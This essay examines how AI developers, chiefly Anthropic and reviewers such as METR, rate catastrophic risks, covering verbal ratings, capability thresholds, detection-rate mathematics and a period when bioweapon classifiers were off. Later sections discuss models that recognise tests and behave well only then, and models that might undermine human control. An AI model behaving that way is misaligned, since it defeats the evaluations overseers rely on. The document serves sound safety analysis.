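AI developers rarely have a failure rate and an upper bound for the catastrophic risks that concern them most. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four of these risks in words. It rates the risk from automated research "very low". It rates both sabotage by AI models and help with known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and help with novel types "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

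Ratings like these reflect the lack of a reliable number, but they are hard to check. A reader can't tell how much evidence would move a risk from "very low" to "low", or whether substantial uncertainty should count against release. Anthropic also considers two quantities for each risk: how much its own systems add to the risk from other developers, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A system could do well on the first quantity but badly on the second.

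Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case on misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour in the model itself, into graded claims. It rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but the four claims beneath that one use only the weaker grades "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. For example, if a model could recognise tests and behave well in them, that could undermine more than one piece of evidence.

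Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Anthropic uses a numerical threshold for automated research: AI progress at twice its pace before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged the threshold unmet, but with less confidence than before. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this judgement with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

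A precise limit is therefore not much use without an agreed way to measure the quantity. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the relevant evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can't repeat the analysis as Gelman and Carpenter could with three published fractions.

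METR had also objected to the February case, finding in its original review (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. A survey is another indirect signal, and asking more people doesn't remove an error they share.

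The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defined their main capability thresholds in words. Google DeepMind added a form of safety margin, an "alert threshold" meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows why such a margin is necessary. In its model, dangerous capabilities lie on a single scale, and a system's estimated level is the most dangerous capability that any test has detected. Tests in this model can miss capabilities but never detect ones that the system lacks, so the estimate is never too high and usually too low.

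If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, with a rate of r per unit, the chance that the estimate is more than g units too low is exp(−r × g), and the average gap is about 1/r. When a system first crosses a threshold, the tests cannot show it. The chance that they do reaches 95% only when the system is about 3/r units past the threshold. A developer who wants 95% confidence of a timely warning should set the alarm about 3/r units below the threshold, which is 1.5 units when r = 2. If no test covers the most dangerous part of the scale, the estimate stops rising there even as the true level continues to rise.

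### What a precise estimate cannot settle

An upper bound on a failure rate accounts for sampling noise, and sometimes for uncertainty about the judge, but not for a safeguard that someone forgot to switch on. Anthropic's February assessment of biological risks relied partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers were not running on some of its traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. However precisely Anthropic had measured the classifiers' error rates, those rates would not have applied to that traffic.

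A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations, noting that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. More testing can make the problem worse. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that a model recognises tests and always behaves well in them. Otherwise, the evaluator's prior for the failure rate is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has an average of 1% and gives the model a 25% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. After 300 clean tests, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the model is recognising tests to

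0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 31%

After 3,000 clean tests, it is 78%. The exact figures depend on the prior, but no number of clean tests can lower the probability below the original 10%, because a model that recognises tests would always pass them. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as monitoring of real use or signs in the model's activations that it has recognised a test.

The lack of established methods makes release decisions harder. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead.

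METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) raises a similar doubt. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal risk report.

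In terms of the judge example, they doubted the sensitivity of the whole assessment. A judge with near-zero sensitivity passes dangerous and safe models alike, even if the standard error of its pass rate is very small. Developers can test sensitivity directly by deliberately building models with dangerous goals and checking whether the assessment catches them. They still have to assume that these models resemble the ones they are worried about.
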